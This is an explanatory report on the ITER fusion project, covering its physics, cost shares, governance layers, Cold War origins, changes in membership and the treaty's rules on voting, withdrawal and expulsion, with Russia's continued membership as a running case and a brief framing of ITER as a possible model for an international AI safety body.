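# ITER: how a fusion research project has kept rival powers as members, and what an AI safety body could take from it

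## What is ITER, and who belongs to it?

ITER, originally short for International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Seven parties are building it: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The project grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The seven parties signed its treaty, the ITER Agreement, on 21 November 2006, and it came into force on 24 October 2007. The treaty has a term of 35 years and makes the signatories, called Members, jointly responsible for building, operating and dismantling the reactor. Some researchers have since proposed ITER as a model for an international AI safety body, which would need several of the same governments to work together.

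### Fusion and the tokamak

Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, merges light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. ITER's fuel will be deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The European Commission calls this mixture the most promising for energy production. Its advantage is that it reacts easily by the standards of fusion. *Status of ITER*, by project scientists Abreu and Pitts (2026), puts the likelihood of a deuterium-tritium reaction at about a hundred times that of a reaction between two deuterium nuclei. Each deuterium-tritium reaction produces a helium nucleus with 3.5 million electronvolts of energy and a neutron with 14.1 million, so the neutron carries four-fifths of the total.

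Nuclei repel one another, and they fuse only at temperatures above 100 million degrees. No solid container survives contact with matter that hot. But the fuel is then a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, which magnetic fields can hold away from a wall. A tokamak, a Soviet design from the 1950s, does this in a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnet coils. The charged helium nuclei produced by fusion stay inside the field and help keep the plasma hot. The neutrons have no charge, so they fly straight out and heat the surrounding structure, from which a power station would collect its energy.

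ITER's purpose is to get much more heat out of a plasma than goes into it. Nuclear Engineering International gives the target as 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds. That tenfold gain counts only the heating that reaches the plasma, not the electricity that the rest of the plant consumes. According to the online encyclopedia Encyclopedia.pub, the site will draw at least 110 megawatts of electricity, and up to 620 megawatts for 30 seconds at a time. A steam turbine turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so 500 megawatts of heat would yield perhaps 170 megawatts, and only for as long as the plasma lasts. The designers therefore left out turbines and generators, and the heat will go into the atmosphere.

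So the Members will have no electricity to sell or divide. In return for their money, they get knowledge and companies that have learned to make the parts. The ITER Organization's *ITER Members* describes the work as preparation for a prototype power reactor, the next step, and stresses that each Member pays a fraction of the cost and receives all of the scientific results. That makes ITER easier to share than a power station would be, at least until the results become commercially valuable.

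### Seven Members, eleven shares

The EU states share a single seat in ITER, held by Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, a separate legal person founded in 1957. Euratom is also the Host Party, because the reactor is on its territory, and France has separate duties as the Host State.

The Members divide the cost of construction into eleven equal parts. Euratom covers five (45.5%) and the other six Members cover one each (9.1%). Published percentages vary slightly with rounding; Nuclear Engineering International gives 45.6% for Europe. Once the reactor is running, Euratom's share will fall to 34%, a fifth of which France will pay. The shares of Japan and the United States will rise to 13% each, and those of China, India, Russia and South Korea to 10% each.

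Members provide about nine-tenths of what they owe for construction in kind, as finished components, systems and buildings. A Member with a one-eleventh share has in effect promised to make one-eleventh of the machine, by an agreed valuation, and to pay a much smaller sum in cash towards the work on the site. US ITER, the American project office, says in *ITER Project March 2024* (2024) that this makes the Members "strongly mutually dependent".

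### The Council, the Organization and the Domestic Agencies

Three layers of management run the project. The ITER Council is the top layer, and all seven Members sit on it. It normally meets in June and November to review the schedule, budget, technical problems and risks, according to the ITER Organization's *Governance week* (2026). The Council's chair in 2026 was Eisuke Tada of Japan.

The ITER Organization, which sits below the Council, is the international body in southern France that assembles the reactor and will operate it. It calls itself the project's overall integrator and the facility's nuclear operator. As nuclear operator, it is subject to French nuclear law, so it has to satisfy the French safety authority as well as its own Members. Its Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, began a five-year term in October 2022.

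The third layer consists of seven Domestic Agencies, one in each Member, which order and deliver that Member's share of the parts. Each agency has its own staff and budget and signs contracts directly with industry at home, so most of the spending on ITER never passes through the ITER Organization's accounts.

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the plasma, shows how the layers fit together. It has nine sectors of 440 tonnes each. South Korea made four and Europe five, according to the ITER Organization's *Two-thirds of ITER tokamak core now in place* (2026). Europe's Domestic Agency, Fusion for Energy, worked with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto to build its last sector, which arrived in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News's *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). On site, crews join each sector to a thermal shield and two magnet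 coils of about 310 tonnes each. The main contractor for assembling the tokamak is a consortium led by the Chinese company CNPE, according to the ITER Organization's *Sector module #7 finalized*. A Chinese-led contractor therefore installs the Korean sectors, on a site where Russians and Americans also work.

At the end of 2025 the ITER Organization had 1,092 staff, according to its *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). It also had 219 project associates, whose home institutes employ them and lend them to the project, and about 500 external contractors.

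| Member | Share of construction cost | Staff, end of 2025 | Project associates, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euratom | 5/11 | 684 | 25 |
| China | 1/11 | 100 | 15 |
| India | 1/11 | 19 | 152 |
| Japan | 1/11 | 58 | 5 |
| South Korea | 1/11 | 73 | 6 |
| Russia | 1/11 | 103 | 16 |
| United States | 1/11 | 42 | 0 |

The remaining 13 staff came from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Russia had 9.4% of the staff, slightly more than its share of the cost, and the United States had 3.8%, less than half of its share. India had very few staff, but more than two-thirds of the associates were Indian. The ITER Organization hires nearly all of its staff directly (only five were on secondment), so these figures reflect individual career choices as well as national policy.

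### The machine at the end of 2026

On 25 and 26 November 2026 the assembly crew lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine modules into the pit where the machine will stand. Each module is a 40-degree slice of the ring, more than 16 metres tall, so seven cover 280 degrees. It was the first module the crew had to fit between two already in position. Voltgrid News reported in *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) that the load weighed about 1,400 tonnes including the lifting rig, the descent took four hours, and the side clearance was 48 millimetres at the tightest point.

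All the large components for the machine's core are now on site, and the ITER Organization expects to install the last two modules by the second quarter of 2027, as Luo Yu (罗毓) of the news agency Xinhua reported in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* (2026). Welders will then join the nine sectors into one sealed chamber. Installation has sped up since April 2025, when the first module went in. Earlier this year, the last module was still scheduled for December 2027.

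The ITER Organization says the project is almost six months ahead of Baseline 2024, the schedule its managers drew up after long delays. Earlier plans had the machine starting in 2018 and then in 2025, whereas Nuclear Engineering International now gives 2035 for the first operation with deuterium alone. The 500-megawatt runs also need tritium and will come later. The six-month lead is good news about the assembly work, but it is small compared with the years the project had already lost.

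### Membership on paper and membership in practice

Several of ITER's members treat one another as adversaries. The United States and EU states have sent Ukraine weapons to use against Russia's army and have imposed heavy sanctions on Russia. The United States restricts sales of advanced technology to China. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on their Himalayan border in 2020. All seven members have still kept building one reactor to a shared design, and the parts each member makes are useless unless the others deliver theirs.

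Russia remains a member of ITER even though the US and the EU have moved to cut other scientific ties with it. In June 2022 the White House announced that it would "wind down" federally funded research with institutions tied to the Russian government. Mitch Ambrose, reporting on the policy for the American Physical Society, gave ITER as an example of a project from which the White House had no authority to exclude Russia. The EU excluded Russian state institutions from various scientific programmes. *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (Euronews, 2026) described a dilemma in Brussels, where officials now see fusion as a strategic priority but the project still relies on Russian expertise and technology.

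ITER's rules do not allow the Members to expel a Member, according to *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, a summary of the Euronews report by the Turkish outlet Harici. This explains why Russia still has a seat on the Council, but not why about a hundred Russians work on the site or why Russian factories send anything there, since a government can keep its seat in an international body and do almost nothing in it.

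It therefore helps to distinguish formal membership from working participation. Formal membership is the legal status of being a party to the ITER Agreement, with a seat, a vote and obligations. Working participation is what a Member does, which can be observed in the parts, staff and cash it provides. Sanctions, a tight budget or a loss of interest at home can stop working participation without changing formal membership.

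Russia shows signs of both. Its minister of science, Valery Falkov, led a delegation of 20 to the site on 16 July 2026, including the research director of the state nuclear company Rosatom. The ITER Organization reported in *ITER Director-General*, an article on the minister's tour, that this was the second Russian visit that week. But a visit takes little effort and is weaker evidence of participation than a delivery.

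The two differ most visibly over cash, though it is unclear whether Russia is involved. The ITER Organization's press release on the Council's meeting of 25 and 26 June 2026, *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), recorded the Members' "strong commitment" to the project's success and did not mention money problems. Three trade unions that represent EU officials gave a different account in an open letter that August, Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). They wrote that the Council had ordered job cuts because it expected several Members to pay in less cash between 2026 and 2028. By their account, Barabaschi told staff on 1 July to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or 20% of annual income, and for the loss of 6 to 8% of positions, which would be some 65 to 87 people based on 2025 staff numbers. The first contracts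 were to end on 30 November.

Those figures imply an annual cash income of around €850 million. This is small compared with the value of the parts, but it pays for the staff and much of the assembly, so a Member that delivers every component on time can still slow the project by withholding its cash contribution.

The letter's signatories are an interested party because they oppose the dismissals. They are also inconsistent about the notice period, which they say was cut from nine months to three in one passage and from six months to four in another. They do not name the Members that are behind with their payments. But they quote dated internal messages at length, including one about work that the Council agreed to postpone across about twenty systems and units. According to that message, the project hopes to catch up on this work when its cash flow improves, possibly before 2029.

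## How did a Cold War proposal come to include seven powers?

The plan for a shared reactor involved more than two countries from the start. At a breakfast meeting in New York on 25 October 1985, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, suggested to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, that their countries build a prototype fusion reactor with the socialist states, China, Western Europe and Japan. He raised it late in a long presentation on missiles, nuclear tests and chemical weapons, according to the minutes, the US Department of State's *The Secretary's Meeting with Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze* (1985). The present seven Members took another twenty years to come together, during which Canada joined and then left for good, and the United States left and rejoined.

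### Scientific ties before 1985

In the 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union each studied fusion in secret, alongside their work on thermonuclear weapons. According to *Fusion divided*, by the historian Hof (2025), the three governments declassified part of their fusion research before a 1958 conference in Geneva and discovered how much they had duplicated. They released only research on magnetic confinement, the approach tokamaks use. Inertial confinement, which uses lasers or particle beams, stayed secret because it is close to the physics of the hydrogen bomb.

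Official cooperation followed in June 1973, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement on atomic energy that included fusion as one of its three subjects. A joint fusion committee met every year from 1974, except in 1980. The exchanges stopped for nearly two years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, then resumed on a narrower range of topics.

The agreement came up for renewal in 1983, and papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Treaties & Agreements* record what American officials thought of it. The Department of Energy strongly favoured renewal. Soviet scientists had invented the tokamak, which had taken most of the department's fusion money for ten years. Soviet scientists could also read almost all American work in open journals, whereas the Americans relied on visits to learn the details of Soviet work. The intelligence agencies worried about losing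 technology through Soviet access to equipment, and wanted to limit exchanges to theory and data analysis. The Defense Department made no recommendation. The administration kept the agreement going.

Scientists from Europe, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union had also been working since the late 1970s on INTOR, a plan for an experimental tokamak that no government had promised to build. Teams met in Vienna two to four times a year under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The ITER Organization describes INTOR as very close to ITER in concept but much more loosely organised, and says it never reached a real design phase.

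### Velikhov, Gorbachev and the Geneva statement

Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had led the Soviet fusion programme since 1973, had known Mikhail Gorbachev since they were students. The Western powers had been discussing fusion cooperation without the Soviet Union since their 1982 summit at Versailles, but the talks had stalled. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and was preparing to visit President Mitterrand in Paris. In an interview with Petrov (2015), *Evgeny Velikhov*, Velikhov said he proposed that Gorbachev offer a joint project, and that Gorbachev liked the idea and brought him to the meeting, where Mitterrand took it up at once. Velikhov said he had told Michael Roberts, a US Department of Energy official, beforehand, and Roberts had been sure that nothing would come of it.

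Velikhov had diplomatic aims, but he also thought international interest would help his own programme, and he later said he "made use of this situation", according to the ITER Organization's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*. He saw fusion as a field in which Soviet scientists could work with any country as equals. American researchers were open to the idea partly because they were short of money. Federal spending on fusion had dropped from $483 million in 1984 to $382 million for fiscal 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars*.

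Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November and issued a 13-point joint statement on the 21st. In the last point, on fusion, the two leaders "advocated the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in obtaining this source of energy "for the benefit of all mankind". It did not commit either side to building or paying for anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues* listed fusion alongside an air-safety agreement that set up a communication link between Alaska and the Soviet Far East. William Martin, who was executive secretary of the US National Security Council, therefore exaggerated when he later called the fusion project the only tangible product of the summit.

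### Did the Pentagon object?

Velikhov remembered Caspar Weinberger, the US Secretary of Defense, and Richard Perle, one of his senior officials, as "totally against the initiative". Perle asked him why the United States needed Soviet fusion. Charles Newstead, a physicist at the State Department, recalled "shouting matches" in the White House Situation Room with officials who feared giving away the secrets of "Star Wars", Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. Martin wrote in 2012 that some people in the government had expected the project to help the Soviets militarily. Velikhov, Newstead and Martin all supported the project and were recalling events at least 24 years earlier. In the ITER Organization's quotations, Newstead and Martin did not say which department the opponents came from.

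The written objections from 1985 came from elsewhere in the government. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, attacked the proposal five days before the summit, in a memo of 14 November held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985 (5)* (1985). He put the cost at $3.5 billion and complained that officials had let political appeal override science, cost and "technology transfer concerns". The plan also contradicted the administration's own policy, which had frozen fusion budgets and ruled out demonstration projects. He worried more that cooperation would further divide American scientists over missile-defence research while the administration was trying to recruit them for it. He also had a stake in the matter, because in October he had proposed that the two leaders' science advisers choose the fields for cooperation, and the State Department had opposed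 the idea.

Keyworth sent copies to Weinberger and to William Casey, the director of the CIA, so the Pentagon knew of his objections. The Department of Energy had already told Casey's staff about the Soviet offer on 4 November, according to *Proposed US-USSR Prototype Magnetic Fusion Reactor* (Casey and Nall, 1985). The pages the CIA has released contain no opinion on the offer, but the agency withheld one page. Weinberger and Perle may well have opposed the project, but the evidence is Velikhov's memory. The worry about technology transfer is much better documented.

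The White House addressed that worry in a fact sheet, *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), released on the day of the joint statement. It argued that there was little left to leak, since scientists in many nations understood the basic science and several countries, including the Soviet Union, had already built advanced machines. It also promised "strict adherence" to the guidelines of COCOM, the Western committee that restricted exports of sensitive technology to communist countries. The project therefore went ahead under existing export controls.

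This was possible largely because the three governments had declassified magnetic fusion research in 1958. A joint project on laser fusion would have required them to share weapons-related secrets. Magnetic fusion mostly raised concerns about equipment, which officials could review case by case. Those reviews were still necessary decades later, when Roberts chaired the ITER Council's working group on export control.

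### From four parties to three, 1986 to 2001

At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union formed a committee with Euratom and Japan, and in March 1987 the committee chose the name ITER. The same four parties had worked on INTOR. Shevardnadze had named China in 1985, but it was not included. Roberts told Degitz (2015), in *Michael Roberts*, that the United States had proposed the four-party arrangement by the end of 1986. He had also heard that Reagan liked the idea of American and Soviet engineers living and working together.

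The parties took on obligations gradually. They began a conceptual design in April 1988 under the IAEA, and the energy minister Michael Spicer told the British parliament that the work would be limited to that design and would last until the end of 1990 (Hansard (1988)). A detailed engineering design was to come next. In November 1991, Leskov's *There Is No Doubt About It, the Thermonuclear Reaction Will Work*, in the newspaper Izvestiya, listed the Soviet Union as a party to the new design agreement. The Soviet Union dissolved the following month, and Russia took its place in the engineering work.

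When Russia replaced the Soviet Union in the project, there was little to disrupt, because no member was yet obliged to supply any part of a reactor. Velikhov also provided continuity, chairing the ITER Council during the technical design phase and again from 2010 to 2012.

The United States meanwhile came to depend on ITER. Its scientists had planned a national machine called BPX, but the estimated cost rose and foreign partners did not come forward. A government task force recommended making ITER the key next step instead (Fusion Energy Advisory Committee, 1992). A central team of about 150 scientists and engineers worked on the design for the next six years, with much larger teams in the four parties' laboratories and companies. The supporting research cost about $850 million.

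### Why the United States left and returned

In 1997, Weston Stacey, a nuclear engineer who had led the American INTOR team, itemized the projected cost of building ITER in *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology. Components would cost $6 billion, buildings and site facilities $1.3 billion, engineering and management $1.16 billion, and the remaining component tests $250 million. An allowance for uncertainty brought the total to about $10 billion. Operation would cost $500 million a year.

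The whole US fusion budget that year was $232 million, down from about $600 million in the late 1970s after adjusting for inflation. A quarter of $10 billion, spread over the planned ten years of construction, would have been $250 million a year. Congress had also refused twice in a decade to pay for a new American tokamak. The United States had already cut its annual payment for the design phase from a promised $85 million to $55 million, and Energy Department officials suggested continuing at that rate during construction, which would have covered about 5% of the cost. Stacey, who wanted his country to stay in, doubted that construction could go ahead on those terms.

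Some physicists also suspected that the plasma would perform less well than its designers predicted. But a review panel of about 80 scientists and engineers had judged the design a sound basis for negotiations, so the price was the bigger obstacle. President Clinton's science advisers suggested a simpler machine, which a technical team later estimated would cost half as much, but the other parties informally turned it down.

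The design agreement was due to end in July 1998, and the United States withdrew that year. Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003) gives the $10 billion estimate as the reason, and AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) adds concerns about project management. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on. They had rejected the Americans' cheaper machine, but they then scaled ITER back to a projected $5 billion and approved the final design in 2001.

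President George W. Bush announced the US return on 30 January 2003. He spoke of energy security and cleaner air in his *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration*. American fusion scientists and the National Research Council had recommended rejoining, and the administration considered the new price reasonable. It expected to pay about 10% of construction costs, or $500 million over eight years. Officials spoke of $50 million a year, which was almost exactly what the Energy Department had been willing to pay in 1997 for half the share.

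The offer may have been optimistic even then. A federal advisory committee estimated that full membership would cost about $100 million a year. Raymond Orbach, the Energy Department's head of science, also pointed out that the United States had so far rejoined only the negotiations.

### China, South Korea and India join, and Canada leaves

Negotiations on building the reactor began in November 2001 without the United States but with a new participant, Canada, which offered a site. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) gives the dates of the later changes.

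| Period | Parties |
| --- | --- |
| Conceptual design, 1988–1990 | Euratom, Japan, Soviet Union, United States |
| Engineering design, 1992–1998 | Euratom, Japan, Russia, United States |
| Start of negotiations, November 2001 | Canada, Euratom, Japan, Russia |
| February 2003 | China and the United States join |
| June 2003 | South Korea joins |
| December 2003 | Canada leaves |
| December 2005 | India joins |

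China, South Korea and India had not been parties to the earlier design work. They could see a finished design and a much lower price before committing. The original four had spent years paying for studies of a machine they might never build.

The Commission does not explain why Canada left, but the timing suggests that losing the site was at least part of the reason. By December 2003, only sites in France and Japan were still in contention, so Canada, which had hoped to host the reactor, could have stayed only as an ordinary contributor.

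India's arrival probably explains why the Members count their contributions in elevenths. The parties had agreed that Euratom would pay 50% of the construction cost and every other party 10%, which adds up to 100% with five other parties. India became the sixth, bringing the total to 110%. The negotiators kept the proportions and reduced the amounts, so Euratom pays five elevenths and each of the others pays one eleventh. They held the surplus in reserve. If the Council agrees unanimously, it can call on the Members for an extra tenth of the original estimate, divided in the same way.

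### Cadarache or Rokkasho

The European candidate was Cadarache, in southern France, and the Japanese one was Rokkasho. Negotiations over the two sites were deadlocked for eighteen months from December 2003. Hosting was expensive, but it would bring work to the region and leave the host with engineers who knew how to build such a machine. Stacey had cited an estimate that hosting would add $6 billion to the local economy over 30 years, although that was for the larger design.

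Ministers settled the matter in Moscow on 28 June 2005. The reactor went to Cadarache, and Japan received a set of concessions:

- Euratom would support a Japanese candidate for Director-General.
- Japanese suppliers would take over some of the parts that Euratom had promised, worth about 10% of the construction cost.
- Japan could have more of the staff than its 10% contribution would justify.
- Euratom and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion projects in Japan, known as the Broader Approach.

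Japan would thus pay for about a tenth of the reactor while its industry made about a fifth of it. Europe would pay for half and make about 40%. The arrangement worked because the negotiators could divide the benefits of hosting, such as contracts, jobs and senior posts, even though the reactor could stand in only one place. It also required Europe to want the site enough to pay for it. Canada, whose site had dropped out earlier, got no comparable package and was no longer part of the negotiations.

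### What made members join and leave

Money explains more of these decisions than diplomacy does. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated what the United States would have to spend to find out early in the next century whether fusion was practical. Working alone, it would have to double or triple its annual fusion budget. With partners, an increase of 20 to 50% might be enough. The office warned that collaboration would mean losing some control over the programme, that the shared machine would probably be built abroad, and that collaboration should not replace a healthy programme at home. Ten years later the US fusion budget had shrunk, and even a shared machine was too expensive.

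In 1958 CERN, the European physics laboratory, tried to organise joint fusion research. Britain was ahead of its neighbours and worked to limit the scheme because it was wary of helping competitors. It then built its own fusion laboratory at Culham. One country could still afford the experiments of the time, so Britain had little to gain from sharing. By the 1980s, the next machine was too expensive for a single country.

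Political hostility interrupted the work after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but neither departure followed a quarrel between rivals. The United States joined the Soviet Union in the project during the Cold War and left in 1998, when its partners were its allies and Russia, with which it was on fairly good terms. Political leaders mattered most at the beginning. INTOR involved many of the same scientists but made little progress for years, until Gorbachev and Reagan backed the idea.

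These cases are few, and all date from before the 2006 treaty. The United States and Canada left while the parties were designing a reactor or negotiating over one, before either country had promised to build any part of it.

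## What does the treaty say about voting, leaving and expulsion?

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) made leaving ITER harder than it was when the United States left in 1998. It came into force in October 2007 and barred all seven Members from withdrawing for ten years. Euratom cannot withdraw for as long as the treaty lasts, and any other Member that leaves still owes its whole share of construction. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a Member. About half a dozen of its 29 articles settle most questions of membership.

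### Which decisions need all seven votes

Article 6 gives each Member a veto over the biggest decisions. The Council must be unanimous to:

- appoint or replace the Director-General, or extend his or her term;
- set the total budget for a phase of the project, or change how the Members share the cost;
- admit a new Member, or recommend an amendment to the treaty;
- adopt staff and financial regulations, or settle the management structure and the size of the staff;
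- approve cooperation agreements with outsiders, take out loans, waive immunity or set a policy on non-proliferation;
- change the system of weighted voting.

The Members try to reach consensus on everything else, and hold a weighted vote if they fail. They can decide the annual budget and accounts, senior appointments below the Director-General and the rules on intellectual property this way. Even with enough votes, the Council cannot reassign the making of a component from one Member to another unless the Members concerned consent, and decisions on safety and licensing also need Euratom's agreement.

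The weights themselves belong in the Council's rules of procedure. The negotiators' draft of those rules, which the European Commission attached to its 2006 proposal, gave the Members these votes:

| Member | Votes during construction | Votes during operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euratom | 3 | 6 |
| Japan | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 3 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
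| Russia | 1 | 2 |
| Needed to pass | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20, from at least four Members |

Under the draft, Euratom needs three allies to pass a decision during construction and one to block it. The other six can outvote Euratom if they all agree. Euratom, Japan, South Korea and the United States, which have all imposed sanctions on Russia, together have the six votes needed to adopt an annual budget against the wishes of Russia, China and India. They could not raise the total budget or choose a Director-General without those three.

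The Council has made difficult decisions despite the vetoes. An independent assessment in 2013 found poor leadership at the top of the ITER Organization and recommended replacing the Director-General early. All seven Members had to agree on a successor. They chose one in November 2014, and he took office the following March, according to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017). Earlier in 2014, Russia had annexed Crimea, and the United States and the EU had imposed their first sanctions over Ukraine. Relations are far worse now, and any extension of Director-General Pietro Barabaschi's term beyond October 2027 also needs Russia's vote.

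### Admitting Members and changing the treaty

Under Article 23, any state or international organisation can join if the Council accepts it unanimously, so Russia can keep a newcomer out. The applicant notifies the Director-General, who must tell the Members at least six months before the Council decides. The Council also sets the terms of membership. Article 19 requires unanimity for cooperation agreements with non-members too. Science|Business pointed out that Britain, which decided not to rejoin Euratom's research programme, would need the agreement of the founding Members, including Russia, to stay even partly involved in ITER.

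Under Article 28, any Member may propose an amendment to the treaty. The Council must recommend it unanimously, and every Member must then ratify it through its own domestic procedure, so a government that voted for an amendment in the Council can still block it by not ratifying it. An amendment takes effect 30 days after the last ratification reaches the treaty's depositary, the Director General of the IAEA, who keeps the original and receives formal notices.

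### The 2042 expiry date

The treaty's 35-year term ends in October 2042. Article 24 reserves the last five years for shutting the machine down, unless France agrees to a shorter period. The negotiators expected ten years of construction and twenty of operation before that, but delays have made this timetable unworkable. The European Commission's *Ex-ante Evaluation* (2025) forecasts that construction will finish in 2034, the first operation with deuterium will follow in 2036 and full fusion power with tritium in 2039. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), also gives 2039 for operation with tritium. Shutdown is due to begin in October 2037, before the tritium experiments for which the Members are building the reactor.

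The Members will almost certainly have to extend the treaty, which requires a unanimous decision. The Council must appoint a committee to advise it by October 2034 and decide by October 2036, around the time the reactor first runs on deuterium. The Council can add no more than ten years in total, and it cannot use an extension to change the nature of the work or the framework for sharing costs.

Even the longest extension, to 2052, would leave only about eleven years between the first deuterium operation and the start of the shutdown. Any Member could veto an extension, or ask for something in return for its vote. This veto may be the most valuable in the treaty, because by 2036 the Members will have paid for the whole machine and used it very little.

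### How a Member leaves, and what it still owes

Article 26 has allowed every Member except Euratom, the Host Party, to withdraw since 24 October 2017. Euratom has to stay because the others could hardly run the reactor if the host left. A departing Member notifies the depositary, and its membership ends at the close of the next financial year, on 31 December of the year after it gave notice.

Suppose a Member gives notice of withdrawal in March 2027. It leaves at the end of the following financial year, on 31 December 2028, about 21 months later. Until then it keeps its seat, its vote and all its obligations. It could wait until December 2027 and still leave on the same day, but notice in January 2028 would postpone its departure to the end of 2029.

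A Member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction. The negotiators valued a one-eleventh share at about $325 million in 1989 prices. If construction ends in 2034, the former Member could have to keep supplying components and cash for up to six years without a vote on the design, schedule or budget.

It is unclear whether a Member that leaves must help pay for later increases in the construction cost. A Member can veto an increase in the total budget, but once it has left, the others can approve one without it. The former Member could argue that it owes only what it had accepted before leaving, because Article 26 preserves obligations that arose before withdrawal. The others could reply that the article refers to the former Member's contribution to "the construction cost" and sets no ceiling. The ITER Organization has to document the details in consultation with the departing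 Member, which leaves room for bargaining.

Leaving does save the Member the cost of running the reactor, which the negotiators estimated at $188 million a year in 1989 prices. Over the planned twenty years, a Member with a 10% share would pay $376 million, more than its share of construction. The United States and Japan, with 13% each, would each pay about $489 million.

A Member that leaves in 2028 also avoids the cost of dismantling the reactor, since Article 26 charges this only to Members that withdraw during operation. The negotiators estimated this cost at €530 million in 2001 prices, so a 10% share would be €53 million. They also agreed that a Member leaving during operation would pay only for the liability that had built up by the time it left.

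These estimates are old, and actual costs have risen a great deal, but the incentives they show still apply. A Member gains very little by leaving early in construction, because it has to pay for the machine anyway. It gains most by leaving just before the reactor starts, but by then it would have paid for a machine that others will run.

### No article provides for expulsion

Under Article 4, the Members are the parties to the treaty. A Member stops being a party if it withdraws, the treaty expires, or all the parties agree to terminate it. None of the 29 articles lets the Council expel a Member, suspend its vote or exclude it from meetings.

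Other organisations do have such powers. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly, on the Security Council's recommendation, to expel a state that persistently violates the Charter's principles. A state that is two years behind with its dues also loses its Assembly vote. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the expulsion clause in its founding statute to end Russia's membership within three weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

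The Members could add a similar clause to the ITER Agreement, but the Member they wanted to expel would first have to vote for the amendment and then ratify it. Article 6 gives the Council "such other powers as may be necessary" for the project's purpose, and the Members might argue that these include expulsion. But the same article requires a unanimous vote to use those powers, and no rule stops a Member from voting on its own case. The drafters did address conflicts of interest in Article 25, which prevents the Council's chair from mediating in a dispute that involves his or her own government.

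Starting again without the unwanted Member would be no easier. The other six could sign a new treaty, but the ITER Organization, in which all seven vote, would still be the reactor's nuclear operator and, under the draft financial regulations, would own every part it had accepted. Euratom could not withdraw from the old treaty, and ending it early would require the consent of all seven.

### Could general treaty law remove a Member?

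Some people who call exclusion impossible are thinking of its consequences. Alice Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a Swedish member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, a written question to the Commission, that in practice nobody could exclude one party "without jeopardising the survival of the project as a whole". That could be true even if the law permitted exclusion.

Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation, is not convinced by such arguments. In *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), she points out that CERN ended its cooperation with Russian state institutions, and concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. She accepts that CERN's contracts and decision rules differ from ITER's, and she does not identify a legal route for excluding a Member from ITER.

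The most plausible route is material breach, under the general rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention does not directly bind all the Members, since India has not joined it, the United States has not ratified it, and Euratom is not a state. But the International Court of Justice has treated its rules on breach and changed circumstances as largely stating customary law, which applies beyond the convention's parties.

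Under Article 60 of the convention, if one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others may by unanimous agreement suspend or end the treaty between themselves and that party, which has no vote on the decision. Every other way of excluding a party requires its consent.

The conditions are hard to meet. A member must repudiate the ITER Agreement itself or violate a provision essential to its purpose. The invasion of Ukraine violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, but the ITER Agreement does not make membership depend on keeping the peace. Refusing outright to deliver a major component would be a stronger case, as would using ITER technology for weapons, which Article 20 prohibits.

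All six other Members would also have to agree. In Russia's case, they include China and India, which have not joined the Western sanctions. A Member specially affected by the breach could suspend its own treaty relations with the offender, but the offender would stay on the Council. International lawyers disagree about whether a breach can justify expulsion from an organisation whose founding treaty does not mention expulsion.

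The convention's rule on changed circumstances is less useful. Under Article 62, a party may withdraw from a treaty, or suspend it, after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of its consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations it still has to perform. A party can use this rule to release itself from a treaty, but not to expel another party. At most, it might give Euratom an argument for leaving despite Article 26 of the ITER agreement.

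Courts rarely accept such arguments. Hungary cited political change, among other things, after abandoning a system of dams on the Danube that it had agreed in 1977 to build with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, holding that the political conditions of 1977 had not been closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose. The ruling weakens the case of any government that tries to leave a joint construction project on the grounds that relations between the members have changed.

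The European Court of Justice was more receptive in 1998, when it upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia after war broke out there. But the Community had suspended only benefits that it was itself granting under a trade agreement.

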